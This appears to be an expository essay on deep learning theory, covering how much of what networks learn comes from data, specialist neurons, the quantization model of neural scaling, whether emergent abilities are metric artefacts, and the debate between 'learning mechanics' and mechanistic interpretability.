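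A 2016 experiment showed the same thing with real networks, which easily fit random labels. Two networks with the same design and training method can both reach zero training error, one on random labels and the other on true ones, but only the network trained on true labels does better than chance on new examples. A theory whose equations contain only the width, the depth and the learning rate would make the same prediction for both networks.

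Researchers know some of the structure that datasets share. Simon and colleagues list power laws in the spectra of images and sounds, Zipf's law for word frequencies, and the nesting of parts within parts in images and text. These general properties help explain why one method works on many datasets, but not what a model learned from a particular dataset. A comment on *Quick Paper Review*, a critical response to Simon and colleagues, gives an example of what is missing. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to work this out from the tasks' loss functions.

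The same commenter thinks deep learning theory is now so sophisticated that its weak connection to the best language models is evidence, and that theorists should look for the missing complexity in the data. The reviewer replies that one theory's failure is no reason to expect another to be useful. The learner matters too, since a rock doesn't generalise from any amount of data.

The reviewer is right about the learner, because a lazy network can need far more examples than a network that learns features, even when the data are the same. Simon and colleagues want theories of both data and learning. They hope that a small set of statistics captures what a model learns from its data, but they leave open which statistics and whether they change during training.

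### Neurons that take on particular jobs

Mean-field theory works well when many neurons share each role, but training can also produce a few specialists.

Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, estimated how many specialists to expect in networks trained by Bayesian learning. One of their targets was the cubic function discussed earlier, which depends on a single hidden direction u in d dimensions. In their theory, the number of examples a network needs is roughly proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability that a random network computes the target. They predict that the trained network will have the arrangement of neurons that minimizes this quantity.

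For a network with one hidden layer of width n, a simplified version of the calculation has two parts. The random weights of a neuron have a component along u with variance 1/d, so a component of size 1 has a probability of roughly e^(−d/2). If M neurons specialise in this way, the cost is Md/2. The output weights have variance 1/n, so the specialists together send out a signal with variance of about M/n, and raising that signal to size 1 costs n/(2M). The total,

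Md/2 + n/(2M),

is smallest at M = √(n/d).

With n = 10,000 and d = 100, the cost is about 5,000 for one specialist, 1,000 for ten, and 5,000 for 100, so the network should have about ten. A lazy network, which has no specialists, would have a cost on the order of d³, or a million. When Rubin and colleagues widened a network while keeping the data fixed, the number of specialists grew in proportion to √(n/d), as predicted.

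These ten specialists make up 0.1% of the layer but produce nearly all of the learned signal. Deleting one of them would remove about a tenth of that signal, while deleting one of the other 9,990 neurons would change almost nothing. If neurons become specialists independently of one another, the number of specialists varies by about three from one network to the next, so the layer's behaviour is much less predictable than we would expect from its width of 10,000.

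Extra width helps slowly in this example, because a layer of a million neurons would still have only about 100 specialists. Rubin and colleagues found that a network of ReLU neurons that learned a parity task had a finite number of specialists, which did not grow with width. In such a network, averaging over neurons may not remove the randomness, however wide the layer is. Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem on infinite width assumes a bounded activation function partly to rule this out, since a single ReLU neuron can have an arbitrarily large output.

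Networks can also reach the same performance in different ways. In a network with two hidden layers, the specialists for u may sit in the first layer or the second. If the widths and the input dimension grow together, both arrangements need a number of examples proportional to d. But when Rubin and colleagues widened only the first layer, the specialists moved from the first layer to the second. Knowing how the required number of examples scales with d is therefore not enough to tell which layer learned the hidden direction.

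Specialisation is a problem for the simplest mean-field theories, but another simple theory can describe it. Rubin and colleagues derived their predictions with pen and paper by working out only how quantities scale, not the exact learning curves. They call their method heuristic, and it requires a theorist to propose which features the neurons might specialise in. This is easy when the target is a cubic in one known variable, but for a language model, finding the candidate features is most of the problem.

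### How sudden skills can produce a smooth loss

A smooth average can hide abrupt changes in its parts. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate facts and skills, or "quanta", each of which the network either has or lacks. Rank the skills from most to least useful, and let skill k matter for a fraction of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant. If each skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, and a network has learned the m most useful ones, the loss it could still remove is proportional to

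Σ_{k>m} k^(−(α+1)) ≈ ∫_m^∞ k^(−(α+1)) dk = m^(−α)/α.

So the remaining loss falls as a power of the number of skills. With α = 1, ten skills leave 5.8% of the removable loss, and 100 skills leave 0.6%. The network learns each skill all at once, but after m skills the next one removes only about α/m of the remaining loss, or 1% when α = 1 and m = 100. These steps are so small that the loss curve looks smooth.

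The model also gives scaling laws. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, m is proportional to the size N of the network, and the loss falls as N^(−α). If a network learns a skill only after meeting it in a certain number of examples, then m grows as P^(1/(α+1)) with the number of examples P, and the loss falls as

P^(−α/(α+1)).

Michaud and colleagues built a task that fits these assumptions. It combines 500 small problems, each asking whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 is odd or even. They chose α = 0.4, which makes the most common problem about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest. The average loss fell smoothly, roughly along the predicted power laws, but the loss on each problem stayed high and then dropped suddenly. Networks learned the more frequent problems first, roughly in order, though the order was less regular when only the network's size varied.

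This model's loss formula meets the standard for emergent simplicity because its number of constants does not grow with the network. The list of learned skills does not meet the standard, since it grows in proportion to the number of weights. But someone who already had the full list of skills, in order of usefulness, would need only the number m to know everything the network can do. Nearly all the complexity would then be in the data, which makes the lack of a good theory of data more serious.

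Real language models fit the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues examined the losses of Pythia, a family of open language models, on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that many skills contribute to predicting a typical token. They also acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one training run for each size.

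They then looked for the skills themselves. If a model uses the same mechanism to predict two tokens, the gradients of its loss on those tokens should be similar. They grouped 10,000 tokens by gradient similarity and found many coherent clusters, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The scaling of the loss implied that cluster size should fall with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08. They measured an exponent of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

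This agreement is weak evidence for the theory because the measurement doesn't distinguish between the two powers. They correspond to α = 0.08 and α = 0.24, and halving the removable loss would take about 4,200 times as many skills in the first case and 18 times as many in the second. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with the number of training steps, although it predicts the effect of network size well.

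The calculation makes the objection about averages more precise. Suppose a skill matters for one token in ten million and lowers the loss on those tokens by 10. Learning it lowers the average loss by one millionth. The forecast of the 2.8-trillion-weight model's final loss was accurate to about 0.0024, so about 2,400 such skills could be present or absent within its margin of error.

### Are new abilities really sudden?

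If the quantization model is right, the unexpected abilities Steinhardt had in mind in 2022 can appear while the average loss follows a smooth law. In the same year, Jason Wei and colleagues documented "emergent abilities" on tasks where smaller language models did little better than chance and larger ones did much better. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that these jumps are artefacts of the metric used to measure performance.

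Suppose a model gets credit for a ten-token answer only if every token is right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it passes with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the pass rate rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although the model improves steadily. In reviewing earlier work, *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) notes that the same can happen with skills. If a task requires several skills, their success rates multiply, so the combined ability can emerge sharply even if each skill improves smoothly.

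Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation probably accounts for many of the reported jumps, and it helps with forecasting, because someone who measures p can anticipate the ability. But it can't account for all of them. On the parity problems, the loss itself dropped suddenly, even though it is a continuous measure that gives partial credit. A jump caused by a strict metric can also matter in practice, because a program with ten essential lines is of little use if only nine are right.

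Michaud and colleagues suggest a different way to forecast abilities: estimate how often a skill would help predict the training text. In their model, a skill that is ten times rarer needs ten times as much data. For most interesting abilities, though, nobody knows how to estimate that frequency.

Krakauer and colleagues would settle the question by looking for a new coarse-grained description instead of a jump in test score. For example, a network could add two three-digit numbers by storing the answers in a table with a million entries, or by adding column by column and carrying, which takes only 200 cases (ten digits times ten digits, with or without a carry). A network that switched from the table to the rule would have a much shorter description, whether its test score jumped, rose gradually or stayed the same.

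By this standard, small networks that learn modular addition are a good example of emergence, because a few waves describe what their neurons compute. A sharp rise in a benchmark score counts only if someone also finds a shorter description of what happens inside the model. The standard is reasonable if "emergence" is meant to explain something. Unexpected abilities are just as important to the people who have to prepare for them, whether or not they meet it.

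### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues respond to the problem of content by dividing the work. In their programme, which they call "learning mechanics" by analogy with statistical and quantum mechanics, they study the training process and aim to predict aggregate quantities such as the loss. They acknowledge that the programme will leave things out, since a map at the full resolution of the world would be as large as the world.

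Simon and colleagues leave the study of what a network has learned to mechanistic interpretability, where researchers reverse-engineer trained networks to find the features the networks represent and the circuits that use those features. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They doubt that mathematics can handle meaning directly. Nobody can write down a formula that uses the pixels of a photograph to tell dogs from cats, so people train networks to do it.

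Interpretability and the theory of training are supposed to help each other. Interpretability researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, that only a few parts of a network carry out a given computation, and that complex computations are combinations of simpler ones. A theory of training could establish when these assumptions hold and explain how circuits form. Interpretability gives theorists specific phenomena to explain. The best example so far is modular addition, where researchers reverse-engineered trained networks before there was a theory.

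Some sceptics point out that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that the systems worth explaining are recent and that other sciences also took decades. They accept that a theory of a whole language model is far away, but they expect "local theories" of its parts to be useful sooner, as rules for scaling the learning rate already are. Another objection is that AI will understand itself before people understand it. Simon and colleagues answer that humans working with AI are more likely to make the important advances than AI alone, and that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can follow.

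The division of labour is sensible, but accepting it means conceding much of the objection. *Quick Paper Review* argues that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithms that any particular network has learned, so it could not be used to audit one. The review also argues that Simon and colleagues make a better case that there will be some theory than that it will be broad or useful. Most of the research so far explains phenomena that experimenters had already found. The main practical success is µP, and engineers could have found its rules by experiment or from a toy model.

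The reviewer soon withdrew part of this. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* credits research on mean-field limits and µP with cumulative progress and predictions that experiments confirmed. The reviewer had been thinking mainly of the neural tangent kernel, and had assumed µP was the achievement of one brilliant person. But the second review still considers a stronger theory far from established. Such a theory would explain why overparameterized networks generalise, why certain designs work and, on the question of content, which features a network learns.

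In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that years of interpretability research have failed to give insight into the behaviour of AI systems, and they blame a flawed basic assumption. They note that Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving this work a lower priority. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took the opposite view a month later and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, the programme leaves the content of what networks learn to a field that can't explain it. Interpretability can succeed completely on a small network with one task, as it did with modular addition, but there is far more to explain in a language model. Simon and colleagues themselves describe interpretability as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement.

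Averages are also a poor guide to rare failures. Learning mechanics favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over guarantees about the worst case, but someone checking a model for safety may care most about an action it takes once in ten million tokens. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) proposes a research agenda to find limits on how much a coarse description can leave out. Such a limit would be useful even without a full account of what the model has learned.

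### A network as many simple circuits

A more ambitious reply extends mean-field theory to some of what a network has learned. According to one conjecture, a large network consists mostly of simple circuits that work side by side. One circuit might continue a phrase from earlier in the text, and another might add days of the week. Each circuit is so simple that an ordinary network is almost infinitely wide compared with the width the circuit needs. A mean-field theory could then describe each circuit, even though no such theory could describe the whole network.

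The circuits would still affect one another because they share limited resources, most importantly the total size of the weights, which training often penalises. A circuit that shares this total with thousands of others has smaller weights than it would have alone, as if the penalty were stronger. Strong penalties on the weights tend to favour feature learning, so even in a network with lazy scaling, each circuit might behave as if it were alone in a network that learns features. If this is right, theorists could solve the circuits one at a time and represent the effect of all the others by a single adjustment to the penalty. This would be another mean-field approximation, with circuits in place of neurons.

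Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem gives the conjecture some support, because it implies that infinite width does not prevent a network from doing a small circuit's task. The agreement between theory and experiment on modular addition also gives it some support. But each network in those experiments had only one task, so the experiments don't show how circuits share a network.

Specialists are a problem here too, because averaging over neurons will not describe a circuit that depends on only one neuron or a handful of them. Some neurons in vision models do appear to work this way. The circuits may also be less separate than the conjecture requires. Michaud and colleagues suspect that skills form a hierarchy in which some depend on others, and a circuit that uses the outputs of many others can't be solved on its own. Experimenters could test the conjecture by training a single network on modular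 addition with many different primes at once. The theory for one prime already predicts how strong the waves should be for a given penalty, so they could check whether one adjusted penalty accounts for all the circuits together.
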